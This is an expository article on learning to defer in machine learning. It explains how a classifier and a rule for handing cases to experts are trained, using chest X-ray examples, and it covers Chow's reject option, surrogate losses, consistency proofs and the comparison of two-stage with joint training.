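# Learning to defer: training a classifier together with a rule for handing cases to experts

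## The setting: when handing a case to an expert is the best decision

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from data both how to label cases and which cases to hand to an expert. The expert is whoever receives a deferred case. This is usually a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator, but it can be another model, and either can be wrong. The name comes from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), and most later work builds on the formulation in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020).

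Online platforms moderate posts in roughly this way. A model catches obviously prohibited posts, and ambiguous ones go to a human moderator who can draw on cultural context and common sense (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*). Medicine offers an example that is easier to quantify.

### One X-ray, two possible readers

A chest X-ray shows an opacity, a cloudy patch over part of a lung. The patch could be pus, blood or fluid, and the image may not show which. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to explain what a patient's history adds. A persistent cough points towards pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, blood becomes more likely, and so does cancer. The classifier in the study, a 2019 model called CheXpert, receives only the image, whereas a radiologist normally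 also has the treating doctor's notes, the vital signs and the laboratory results.

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with 227 professional radiologists, the CheXpert model read X-rays more accurately than 78% of them on two broad groups of findings. But when the radiologists could see the clinical history, their probability estimates moved 4.0% closer to the reference diagnosis, so the history contains information that the image lacks. The radiologists also did better than the model on X-rays where its prediction was uncertain. A hospital that uses only the model or only radiologists for every patient therefore loses useful information that the other could provide.

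### Training data and the system loss

The training data for a deferral system are triples (x, y, m), where x is the input (the image), y is the true label, and m is the label the expert gave. Each m is a single answer, with no record of how sure the radiologist felt or how often the same radiologist would have answered differently.

The true label can be hard to establish in medicine. Definitive tests do not exist for most chest conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists for probabilities and counted a finding as present when the average exceeded one half. An expert's "accuracy" then means agreement with a panel of better-placed experts, which is a reasonable standard but still depends on human judgment.

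The system learns two functions from the triples. The classifier h maps an input to one of K classes. The deferral rule r, which papers often call the rejector or the router, maps the same input to 0 (keep the case) or 1 (defer it). The rule uses only the input and is applied before anyone consults the expert.

Mozannar and Sontag score the pair with one number, the system loss:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · 1[m ≠ y] ]

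The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over cases. The system loss is therefore the share of cases on which whoever made the decision got it wrong. It excludes the classifier's mistakes on deferred cases and any mistakes the expert would have made on cases that weren't deferred.

Experts also cost money and take time. The loss of every deferred case therefore includes a deferral fee c, whether or not the expert is right. Suppose a system handles 100 X-rays. The classifier keeps 70 and mislabels 7, and the radiologist reads the other 30 and mislabels 6. The system loss is 0.13 without a fee and 0.175 with a fee of 0.15 per reading. The system's coverage is the share of cases that the classifier keeps, here 70%.

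The fee is measured in errors, which makes it easy to set badly. Agarwal and colleagues put the cost of a radiologist's time at about $10 per patient. If a hospital values avoiding one wrong reading at $1,000, the fee is 0.01. A fee of 0.15 would mean that the hospital values avoiding a wrong reading at only about $67.

### The older idea: refusing at a fixed price

Machines that can decline to answer are much older than learning to defer. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a machine to read printed characters damaged by wear and noise. It had one output for each character and one for rejection, and it minimised expected loss under penalties that the designer set in advance. Chow worked out how the error rate of the best such machine falls as it rejects more in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

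This is the reject option, and its optimal rule fits on one line. Write η_k(x) for the class probability, meaning the probability that the true label of case x is class k. If a mistake costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the machine should refuse whenever

max_k η_k(x) ≤ 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the two-class version. At c = 0.2, the machine answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. The decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

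The penalty for refusing a case is the same whether the next reader is a leading specialist or someone who does worse than the model. Madras and colleagues objected to this with an example about skin cancer. A model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should have answered despite its uncertainty.

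They also showed that learning to defer reduces to the older reject option when the expert's loss is the same on every case, because one can include that constant in the penalty for refusing. The reject option therefore suits experts whose skill does not vary from case to case, which is seldom true of doctors and moderators.

### Deriving the optimal rule

Suppose all the relevant probabilities are known. Since the system can choose freely for each input x, it minimises the system loss by always making the choice with the lowest expected loss given x.

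If the system keeps the case and answers k, it errs with probability 1 − η_k(x). The best answer is the likeliest class, and the expected loss is then 1 − max_k η_k(x). If the system defers, what matters is the expert accuracy a(x), the probability that the expert labels case x correctly. The expected loss is 1 − a(x) for the expert's possible mistake, plus the fee c. Deferring is at least as good as keeping when 1 − a(x) + c ≤ 1 − max_k η_k(x), which rearranges to

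a(x) − c ≥ max_k η_k(x).

That is the optimal rule for a single expert. Mozannar and Sontag proved it for the case without a fee and noted that the analysis easily extends to include one. They send ties to the expert, while Nalisnick and colleagues give them to the classifier. The expected loss is the same either way.

The X-ray example can be worked through with invented numbers. Among patients whose image looks like this one, the patch is pus with probability 0.5, blood with probability 0.3 and fluid with probability 0.2. The radiologist is right on 60% of such images. The classifier's best answer is "pus", with an expected loss of 0.5. Deferring has an expected loss of 0.4, so the system should defer. A fee of 0.15 raises the expected loss of deferring to 0.55, and the system should then keep the case, even though the radiologist is more accurate. The break-even fee is 0.1, the gap between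 the two accuracies.

Chow's rule makes the wrong decision for this patient. With a refusal penalty of 0.15, the machine refuses whenever its top probability is at or below 0.85, and here it is 0.5. The rule counts only the 0.15 penalty, but the radiologist will be wrong four times in ten, so the expected loss from refusing is 0.55, compared with 0.5 from predicting. If the expert never errs, a(x) = 1 and the deferral rule becomes Chow's.

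The classifier's uncertainty alone is a poor basis for deciding when to defer. A classifier that is 90% sure should still hand over a case if the expert is right 97% of the time and the fee is small, while one that is 40% sure should keep the case if the expert would be right only 30% of the time.

All of this assumes the best possible classifier, and real ones fall short of it. For a fixed classifier, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the corresponding rule, which defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the threshold c. Suppose the hospital's model answers "blood" for the X-ray above, an answer that is right with probability 0.3. Deferring is better even at a fee of 0.15, since the expert's 0.6 chance of being right minus the fee is 0.45, which is still above 0.3.

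Expert accuracy can also change over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, dropped from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The optimal rule stays the same, except that a(x) becomes the expert's accuracy at the time of the decision. If tiredness lowers the accuracy of the radiologist in the example from 0.6 to 0.49, the system should classify the X-ray itself even when a reading is free.

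### How an expert can beat the best possible classifier

The optimal classifier is by definition the most accurate function of the image, and in this example it is right half the time. How can a radiologist who looks at the same image be right 60% of the time?

A radiologist with nothing but the image could not. Suppose that, once x is fixed, the expert's answer carries no further information about the truth. The expert accuracy is then

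a(x) = Σ_k η_k(x) · P(m = k | x),

an average of the class probabilities, weighted by how often the expert gives each answer. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. A radiologist who always says "pus" reaches 0.5, and one who sometimes says "blood" or "fluid" does worse.

To do better, the expert has to know something about the case that is not in the input. Nalisnick and colleagues write that the human can beat the best predictor on x because the human sees both x and further features z. Here z is whether the patient has a cough, and we suppose that half the patients with this image do. With a cough, the probabilities of pus, blood and fluid are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2; without one, they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Averaging over both groups gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probabilities given the image alone. The radiologist asks about the cough, answers "pus" if there is one and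 "blood" otherwise, and is right with probability ½ · 0.7 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.6.

The whole advantage comes from the patients without a cough. For patients with a cough, both readers answer "pus" and are right equally often. The deferral rule cannot separate the two groups because its only input is the image. Private information, such as whether the patient has a cough, limits how well any such rule can do.

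More training images would not close the gap either. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) list missing features among the reasons why a model can stay unreliable on some inputs however much data it gets. A model with a reject option makes no prediction on such inputs. They may be the best cases for a deferral system to hand to an expert, if the expert has the missing feature.

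Experts can also outperform a real classifier without private information. The classifier may have been trained on too little data or be too simple for the task, and a person may read the same image better. If the classifier already predicts as well as its input allows, an expert can outperform it only by having private information.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

In practice, η_k(x) and a(x) are unknown, and the system has only the triples to learn from. Finding the classifier and deferral rule that make the fewest errors on these triples is difficult because the system loss counts errors and so changes in jumps.

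A system might compute a score for each class and one for deferral, and defer when the deferral score is the highest. If an X-ray's top class score is 0.50 and its deferral score is 0.52, raising the deferral score to 0.53 still sends the X-ray to the radiologist, so the number of errors stays the same. Gradient methods train a model by moving its parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss, but here the slope is zero, so they have no direction to follow. If the deferral score drops below 0.50, the decision flips and the loss can jump. The system loss is also non-convex, so a search that only moves downhill can end at a minimum that is not the lowest. For many classes of model, minimising such a loss exactly is computationally intractable, as Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *AI, Meet Human*.

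The usual solution is to train by minimising a surrogate loss, a smooth and often convex function of the scores, in place of the system loss. Ordinary classifiers also learn this way. They minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the true class, instead of the number of mistakes.

A surrogate that is easy to minimise can still produce the wrong system, because the decisions at its minimum may differ from the optimal ones. A surrogate is consistent if minimising its expected value over all possible functions yields the optimal deferral system, which defers exactly when a(x) − c is large enough and otherwise predicts the most likely class. Mozannar and Sontag found that the loss of Madras and colleagues is not consistent, and they gave the first consistent loss for the problem, which treats deferral as an extra class.

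Consistency is a strong guarantee, but it applies to an ideal situation. It assumes unlimited data and minimization over all possible functions, which are far more than any real network can represent. With a limited model or a few thousand triples, a consistent surrogate can still lead to poor deferrals. Mozannar and Sontag describe consistency as something researchers often treat as a necessary condition for a good loss. That seems about right, because minimizing an inconsistent surrogate can lead to the wrong decisions even with unlimited data and model capacity.

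The optimal rule also compares two probabilities, so a system that estimates them has to get their values right as well as rank the cases correctly. Estimates are calibrated when events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If a system estimates the radiologist's accuracy at 0.6 on images like the X-ray above, when it is really 0.45, it will defer that X-ray and do worse than if it had answered "pus".

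## Why train the classifier and the deferral rule together

For each case, the optimal rule compares the classifier's probability of being right with the expert's. An obvious way to build a deferral system is to estimate the two probabilities separately and hand over the case whenever the expert's is higher. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye.

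### Comparing two confidences

Raghu and colleagues trained three neural networks. The first, the classifier, grades each photograph on a five-point scale of severity; patients at grade 3 or above need a specialist. The second estimates how likely a doctor is to misread the photograph, and the third estimates how likely the classifier is to misread it. The system ranks the photographs by how much the doctor's estimated chance of error exceeds the classifier's, gives the highest-ranked ones to the classifier, and sends the rest to doctors.

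Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of photographs and the classifier alone on about 4%. The best division of work between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of this gain came from second opinions. Raghu and colleagues held the total number of doctors' readings constant, so each photograph the classifier took over freed a doctor to give another photograph an extra reading. A system that asks one expert once per deferred case would not get that benefit. The second network also learned from disagreement among doctors as a stand-in for error, which misses cases where all the doctors make the same mistake.

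Mozannar and Sontag describe the method in a more general form. The classifier learns from the true labels. A second model then learns to predict whether the expert's label matches the true one, which gives an estimate of the expert accuracy a(x). The system defers when that estimate is at least as high as the classifier's top probability. This is two-stage training, since the expert plays no part in fitting the classifier.

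The method is consistent. With unlimited data and no restriction on the functions it can learn, the classifier's top probability approaches max_k η_k(x) and the second model's output approaches a(x). Comparing them then gives the optimal rule.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that two-stage training does as well as joint training, even when the system can learn only a restricted set of classifiers, as long as the set includes the most accurate classifier possible. That classifier picks the most likely label for every input, so no other classifier is more accurate on whichever cases the deferral rule doesn't hand to the expert.

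The argument fails when the best possible classifier cannot be attained. A limited classifier can improve on some cases only by getting worse on others, so it matters which cases it will have to decide.

### A classifier that fits neither group

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and two possible labels. Both the classifier and the deferral rule must be straight lines, or flat planes if the input has more than two features. No straight line can label the whole larger group correctly, because the boundary between the labels is curved in one part and the input lacks the information that separates them in another. The expert has that information from elsewhere and labels every case in this group correctly. In the smaller group, a straight line works well.

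If the classifier is trained on both groups, it has to fit one line to all the cases, and that line will probably not separate the labels in either group. In the better system, the classifier fits only the smaller group, and the deferral rule draws a line between the two groups and sends the larger one to the expert.

Suppose, for illustration, that the larger group has 60 cases and the smaller one 40. The compromise line mislabels a quarter of each group, 25 cases in all. If the expert takes the larger group and labels every case correctly, 10 errors remain. A classifier fitted to the smaller group mislabels only 2 of that group's cases but 30 of the larger group's, which is no better than guessing. It makes more errors than the compromise line when used alone (32 against 25), but fewer when the expert takes the larger group (2 against 10).

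Someone who picks the classifier by its overall accuracy would therefore choose the wrong one. A deferral rule trained afterward cannot easily make up for this, because the classifier's decision boundary is already in the wrong place.

### How much two-stage training can lose

Charusaie and colleagues put bounds on the loss. They measure the flexibility of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can produce all eight assignments of two labels to three points that do not lie on one line, but they cannot produce all sixteen assignments for any set of four points. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 3, and for linear classifiers with n features it is n + 1.

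Write d_H for the VC dimension of the classifiers and d_R for that of the deferral rules. Let Δ be the extra system loss from two-stage training, compared with the best pair that joint training could find. The theorem covers two labels and assumes that both methods solve their training problems perfectly on unlimited data. It states that

1/(d_H + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d_R/d_H.

The construction behind the lower bound is easy to draw for lines in a plane. Four kinds of case sit at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same label. A line can classify any three corners correctly but never all four. The corners are almost equally common, but one is slightly more common than the rest and one is slightly rarer. The expert is right at the most common corner and wrong at the rarest.

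A classifier trained alone misclassifies the rarest corner, since that adds the least error. The expert is wrong there too, so about a quarter of all cases end in error whether the classifier or the expert decides them. With joint training, the classifier instead misclassifies the most common corner, but those cases go to the expert, who gets them right, so no errors remain. The difference in error rate is 1/4, or 1/(3 + 1).

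Δ is a worst case over data and experts but a best case over model classes with the given dimensions, so Charusaie and colleagues could prove the upper bound using a single artificial class. Its classifiers output 1 on at most d_H points and 0 everywhere else, and its deferral rules hand at most d_R points to the expert. A classifier trained without regard to the expert can therefore waste at most d_R of its d_H points on cases the expert will handle. The d_R least valuable points carry at most a share d_R/d_H of the total benefit, which gives the bound.

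This is also the clearest explanation of why the gap shrinks with richer classifiers, which have capacity to spare for cases they will never decide. With d_H = 100 and d_R = 5, the bounds are about 1% and 5%. With d_H = 10,000, they are about 0.01% and 0.05%. Other classes with the same dimensions could have a larger gap, so the theorem does not limit how large the gap might be for a particular neural network. In practice, the advantage of joint training did shrink when Charusaie and colleagues enlarged an image classifier.

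### The first joint losses

Madras and colleagues had already proposed a way to train both parts at once. Their system has a gate π(x), the probability that it defers case x. For each training case, the loss is

(1 − π(x)) · (classifier's loss) + π(x) · (expert's loss).

Both losses are logarithmic, so they depend on how much probability each decision-maker gave to the true label. During training, the system defers at random with probability π(x) and otherwise keeps the case, using a smooth approximation that lets gradients pass through the random draw. After training, it defers whenever π(x) is above one half. The design borrows from the mixture of experts, an older model in which a gate chooses among several networks. Here one member of the mixture is a person or an outside system, which training cannot change.

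Madras and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision-makers who had information the model lacked. In one test they flipped 30% of the decision-maker's answers for one subgroup, such as younger defendants in data on reoffending, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The best deferral systems still outperformed both, and they deferred more often on the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable.

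This method trained the classifier and the gate less jointly than it appears to. Madras and colleagues note that it can help to block the gate's gradient from reaching the classifier, so that the classifier remains a good predictor by itself. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the classifier then trains on ordinary cross-entropy and cannot adapt to the expert. In the two-group example, it would return to the compromise line.

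Mozannar and Sontag also wrote down a version for any number of classes that needs only the expert's label. With p_y(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, this mixture-of-experts loss is

L_mix = −(1 − π(x)) · log p_y(x) + π(x) · 1[m ≠ y].

This loss is not consistent because its two terms are on different scales. The expert's term counts errors and never exceeds 1, while the classifier's term is a logarithm with no upper limit.

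The X-ray from the previous section, with class probabilities of 0.5 for pus, 0.3 for blood and 0.2 for fluid, shows the effect. With unlimited data, the classifier minimises its expected loss by outputting exactly these probabilities. That loss is then their entropy, −Σ_k η_k log η_k, which is 1.03. The expert's expected loss is 1 − a(x), which is at most 1. Minimising L_mix therefore sends this X-ray to any expert, even one who is always wrong, whereas the optimal rule would not send it to an expert with an accuracy below 0.5. Since the entropy is never smaller than 1 − max_k η_k(x), minimising L_mix with unlimited data can lead to deferring too much, but never too little.

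On real images the opposite happened. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with simulated experts who were perfect on the first k classes and guessed at random on the others. They trained with a loss similar to L_mix, but with a logarithmic term for the expert as well. That term is practically 0 when the expert is right and log 10, about 2.3, when the expert is wrong. For every k below 8, the system almost never deferred. Its accuracy stayed at 90.4% even when the expert was perfect on seven of the ten classes. When k was 8 or 9, it deferred for part of the training but had stopped by the end.

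The cause was memorisation. The network was large enough to fit its training images perfectly, so its loss on them fell towards zero, while the expert's stayed at 0 or 2.3. Keeping a training case was therefore never noticeably worse than deferring it. The classifier still got almost one in ten new images wrong, but the training loss did not reflect this. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training the classifier and the deferral rule on different data as a possible fix.

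### Alternating between the two

In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) train the classifier without the gate. They first use the gradients of a classifier trained on all cases to determine when it could still improve as part of a deferral system.

When ordinary training has converged, the average gradient over all cases is zero. That average is the sum of one part from the cases the system keeps and another from those it defers, so if the deferred part is not zero, the kept part must be equal and opposite. A small change in the parameters would then lower the loss on the cases the classifier decides. If the classifier is already optimal for every input, its expected gradient is zero on each one and no such change would help, which agrees with the result of Charusaie and colleagues.

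Their method alternates between choosing the cases and fitting the classifier:

1. Train the classifier on all cases.
2. For each training case, subtract the expert's loss from the classifier's, and sort the cases by the difference.
3. Keep the cases with the smallest differences. If experts can take at most a share b of the cases, keep at least a share 1 − b, and more if the classifier beats the expert on more than that.
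4. Train the classifier further on the kept cases only, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, train a second network to predict from the input alone which cases to defer.

The last step is necessary because the sorting uses the true label and the expert's answer, and neither is available for a new case.

Okati and colleagues proved that each round lowers the system's loss if the training steps are small enough. When the loss is well behaved and convex in the classifier's parameters, they also bound how far the final result can be from the best possible one. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − b)², where b is the maximum share of cases that experts may take, so it is weakest when that share is large.

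A small experiment with 72 artificial data points shows what the method can gain. The true values follow a shallow S-shaped curve in some regions and a steep one in others, but the model can draw only a single S-curve. The expert's answers are noisier in some regions than in others. Okati and colleagues measured the average squared error of four systems:

| Model | Deferral rule | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
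| Trained on all cases | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained on all cases | The best one for this model | 0.0020 |
| Trained for deferral | The best one for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained for deferral | The best one for the other model | 0.0031 |

Joint training cuts the loss by more than half compared with the best two-stage system. But a model trained for deferral is bad on the cases it was trained to pass on, and with the wrong deferral rule it did worse than the two-stage system (last row). A hospital could face the same problem if it trains a classifier around one radiologist and then replaces that radiologist.

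The method also depends on good information about the expert. Suppose two X-rays look the same, and the radiologist happened to read one correctly and the other incorrectly. Step 3 may then defer the first and keep the second, although no rule that sees only the image could tell them apart. Okati and colleagues reduced this noise by using data with several human labels per case, three to five for each tweet in one dataset and more than 30 for each galaxy image in another. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues had only one expert answer per case in *Who Should Predict?* (2023), and they gave this as the reason the method did poorly in their tests. The guarantees apply to the ideal choice of cases, not to the second network's approximation of it in step 5.

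### What changes with large pretrained models

The case for joint training so far rests mainly on the classifier's limited capacity, but a large pretrained network is far more flexible than a straight line. If it can come close to the best possible predictor for a task, training it without regard to the expert should reduce the system's performance only slightly. Results from Mozannar and colleagues in 2023 fit this. They compared methods on nine tasks with real human answers, mostly using pretrained networks, and on every task the simple comparison of confidences came within 1.2 percentage points of the best joint method. They recommend trying it first. Charusaie and colleagues point out that a system may still need to defer even when its classifier is very flexible.

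The way people use these models can also bring back capacity limits. Training data for deferral are expensive because each case needs both a true label and an expert's answer. As Mozannar and colleagues note, people now commonly freeze a pretrained network and train only a final linear layer on top, which makes the classifier linear in the network's features. This restriction does little harm if the features make the task almost linear. Otherwise, the two-group problem can reappear in the feature space, and joint training is worth trying again.

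Two-stage training also has an advantage when expert answers are scarce, because it can fit the classifier on every labelled case and use the cases with expert answers only for the deferral rule. Joint training, in its basic form, has to learn both from the cases with expert answers. Charusaie and colleagues derived error bounds for the two approaches, assuming that the best possible classifier is among those the model can represent. The part of the bound that reflects the classifier's complexity shrinks as cases without expert answers are added in two-stage training, but only as cases with expert answers are added in joint training. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that two-stage training is always better, but it did do better in their image experiment when most of the images had no expert answer. A hospital is in a similar position if it has a pretrained model, a large archive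 of diagnosed X-rays and a few hundred readings by its own radiologists.

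## A consistent loss that treats deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's consistent loss treats deferral as one more class that the network can predict. It scores every decision with the same kind of term, which avoids the mismatched scales of the mixture-of-experts loss.

Earlier work on the reject option often used one function to pick the label and a second function to refuse the case when its value was zero or below. Consistent losses of this kind existed for two classes, but Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, showed why they are hard to extend to more classes. When refusing carries a fixed penalty c, the optimal rule for refusing depends only on the highest class probability. With two classes, that probability also determines the other one. If there are three classes and the highest probability is 0.8,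 the remaining 0.2 can be split between the other two in different ways, and the second function generally ends up depending on the split.

Ni and colleagues analyzed two natural extensions of a two-class loss to K classes. For consistency, the ratio of the loss's two tuning constants would have to equal both 2√((1 − c)/c) and (K − 2) + 2√((K − 1)(1 − c)/c). At c = 0.2 with two classes, both expressions equal 4. With three classes they equal 4 and about 6.7, so no choice of constants makes the loss consistent.

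They left open whether some other loss of this form could succeed. Mozannar and Sontag present their loss as settling the problem, though it does so by giving up the separate function for deferral. Their system defers when the deferral score is at least as high as the highest class score.

### Deferral as one of K + 1 actions

In cost-sensitive learning, every action on a case has a cost, and the aim is to learn which action has the lowest average cost. A deferral system has K + 1 actions, because it can answer with any of the K classes or defer. For a training triple (x, y, m), answering y costs 0 and answering any other class costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the expert's label m is right and 1 if it is wrong. Minimising the average cost is then the same as minimising the system loss.

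The network computes a score g_i(x) for each action. The softmax function turns these scores into positive outputs that add up to 1:

p_i(x) = exp(g_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(g_j(x)).

Write κ_i for the cost of action i on a given case and κ_max for the highest of these costs. The general loss of Mozannar and Sontag is

−Σ_i (κ_max − κ_i) · log p_i(x).

The weight on each action is the cost of the worst action minus its own cost. Suppose the patch on an X-ray is pus and the radiologist identifies it correctly, so answering "pus" and deferring both cost 0. If answering "blood" costs 1 and the milder mistake "fluid" costs 0.4, the weights are 1 for pus, 0 for blood, 0.6 for fluid and 1 for deferring. The weights are never negative, which keeps the loss convex in the scores.

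With costs of 0 and 1 only, the wrong classes drop out. Writing ⊥ for deferral, what remains is

L(x, y, m) = −log p_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log p_⊥(x).

To use this method, a programmer adds one output to an ordinary classifier and changes the loss function. In tests on small photographs, Mozannar and Sontag also tried a separate network for the deferral score and got identical results.

The form is still in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes a version with one deferral term per expert, each weighted by 1 minus that expert's cost.

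### What each term does

If the expert is wrong, the second term is zero, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with deferral as one of the wrong answers. If the expert is right, the true label and deferral both count as correct answers.

The slopes of the loss show how this affects training. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, give them for any number of experts. With a single expert, the slope with respect to score g_i is p_i − 1[i = y] when the expert is wrong and 2p_i − 1[i = y] − 1[i = ⊥] when the expert is right. Gradient descent raises a score with a negative slope and lowers one with a positive slope. Here are the slopes for an X-ray that shows pus, with invented outputs:

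| Action | Current output | Slope if the expert is wrong | Slope if the expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pus (true label) | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Blood | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Fluid | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Defer | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

When the expert is right, training lowers the score for "pus" even though "pus" is the correct answer. Deferral is then correct too, and because the outputs must sum to 1, the loss is lowest when each of the two has an output of 0.5. That minimum is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, so the loss never reaches zero on a case that the expert gets right. Because the split is equal, a single case doesn't favor either answer. Training on similar cases, where the true label varies and the expert is sometimes wrong, determines which one scores higher.

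Mozannar and Sontag also prove that the loss is never smaller than the system loss. Whenever the system's final answer is wrong, some other output is at least as large as p_y, so p_y is at most one half and −log₂ p_y is at least 1. This step needs logarithms to base 2, since the natural logarithm gives only 0.69, but changing the base only rescales the loss and doesn't move its minimum. The bound is not very informative, because on a case that the expert gets right, the loss in base 2 is at least 2, while the system loss without a fee is at most 1. Consistency is therefore a stronger argument for this loss than the bound.

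### Why the minimum gives the optimal rule

Consistency concerns the minimum over all possible functions, so the proof can choose the best outputs for each input x separately. Fix x and average the loss over the true labels and expert answers that occur with it. The average of 1[m = y] is the expert accuracy a(x), which gives

−Σ_k η_k(x) · log p_k(x) − a(x) · log p_⊥(x).

The weights η_1, …, η_K and a add up to 1 + a. Dividing by that sum turns them into probabilities and does not move the minimum. The expression is then an ordinary cross-entropy, which is lowest when the outputs equal those probabilities:

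p_k(x) = η_k(x) / (1 + a(x)) and p_⊥(x) = a(x) / (1 + a(x)).

Mozannar and Sontag reach the same result by setting derivatives to zero. All the outputs have the same denominator, so they are in the same order as η_1, …, η_K and a. The deferral output is largest exactly when a(x) exceeds every class probability. Otherwise, the most likely class has the largest output. This is the optimal rule when the expert charges no fee.

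To illustrate the proof with the running example, suppose 100 patients have X-rays like the one with the opacity. Their true labels contribute 50 terms for pus, 30 for blood and 20 for fluid. The radiologist is right on 60 of them, which adds 60 terms for deferral. The best outputs are the shares of these 160 terms: 0.3125 for pus, 0.1875 for blood, 0.125 for fluid and 0.375 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the system defers. If the radiologist were right on only 45 patients, pus would have 50 of the 145 terms and deferral 45, so the system would answer "pus". An expert who was always wrong would contribute no terms, so the system would never defer to that expert.

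The same formula gives the expert's accuracy as p_⊥/(1 − p_⊥), which here is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. But on a trained network this ratio can exceed 1, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*.

### Changing the weight of cases the expert gets right

Mozannar and Sontag also give a version with an adjustable weight w on the true label in cases where the expert is right:

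L_w(x, y, m) = −(w · 1[m = y] + 1[m ≠ y]) · log p_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log p_⊥(x).

Setting w = 1 gives the original loss. A lower w lets the classifier concentrate more on the cases the expert gets wrong. At w = 0, the only correct answer for each case is deferral if the expert was right and the true label if the expert was wrong.

Any value of w other than 1 makes the loss inconsistent. Let s_k be the probability, given x, that the true label is k and the expert says k. With unlimited data, the output for class k becomes proportional to η_k − (1 − w) · s_k, while the output for deferral stays proportional to a. A value of w below 1 lowers the outputs for classes that the expert recognises, so the system can defer when it should not. A value above 1 has the opposite effect.

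Suppose a radiologist is right on 40% of X-rays like the one above, whatever the patch really is. The system should answer "pus" itself, because that is right half the time. But at w = 0 the weight for pus falls from 0.5 to 0.3, while deferral keeps its weight of 0.4, so the system defers. It should defer only if such a radiologist is right at least half the time, but the accuracy required is a third at w = 0, 40% at w = 0.5 and 100% at w = 2.

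The classifier's own answer can also change. The radiologist who asks about the cough correctly identifies pus in 35 of every 100 of these patients and blood in 25, but never fluid. At w = 0 the outputs are 0.15 for pus, 0.05 for blood, 0.2 for fluid and 0.6 for deferral. The top diagnosis is now fluid, although it is the least likely of the three. This does no harm while the system defers the X-ray, but if the radiologist is away and the classifier has to answer alone, it will answer fluid.

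Mozannar and Sontag tune w on held-out data. To avoid retraining for every value, they suggest training with w = 1 on about 80% of the training data and then fine-tuning on the rest with several values between 0 and 10. They then choose the combination of w and a threshold that gives the best system accuracy. The threshold sets how far the deferral score must exceed the top class score, and it can offset some of the bias that w introduces. Verma and Nalisnick kept w at 1 in their comparisons because it is the only value with a proof of consistency.

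### Why the inconsistent version won with linear models

The inconsistent setting w = 0 gave the best results in Mozannar and Sontag's first experiment. They generated 200 artificial datasets with two labels and ten features, each with 1,000 training and 1,000 test cases. Every dataset mixed two groups in random proportions. The expert used the best rule for one of the groups, and the system could use only linear models.

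At w = 0, the consistent loss gave an average system accuracy 6.39 percentage points higher than two-stage training did (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) and 2.01 points higher than the mixture-of-experts method did. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a system that learned from the true group memberships. At w = 0.5 and w = 1, it only matched two-stage training, so it had no advantage in the kind of problem that Mozannar and Sontag had used to argue for joint training.

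Mozannar and colleagues later explained that this happens because the loss penalises a system for failing to fit the true label even on cases that it defers. Suppose the expert is right, the deferral output is 0.98 and the output for the true label is 0.01. The system makes the correct decision, but at w = 1 its loss is 4.63, far above the 1.39 it would get by splitting the probability evenly between the two outputs. At w = 0 the loss is 0.02. With w = 1, a linear classifier still has to fit the group that it will hand over, which pulls it back towards the compromise line that fits neither group.

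The inconsistency of w = 0 is also harmless in this experiment. The expert applies a fixed rule to the same ten features, so x determines the expert's answer. With two labels and unlimited data, minimising the loss at w = 0 then gives an optimal system, which defers when the expert's answer is the more likely label and otherwise predicts the other label. The inconsistency can be harmful when the expert has information that is not in x, as the radiologist does in the X-ray example.

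### Photographs and experts who know some of the classes

Mozannar and Sontag next used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, and the same simulated experts, who know only the first k classes. The classifier was a 28-layer network that reached 90.47% accuracy alone. They had deliberately weakened it by making it smaller and leaving out the usual random changes to the training images. With those random changes and careful tuning, networks of this type could reach 96.2%.

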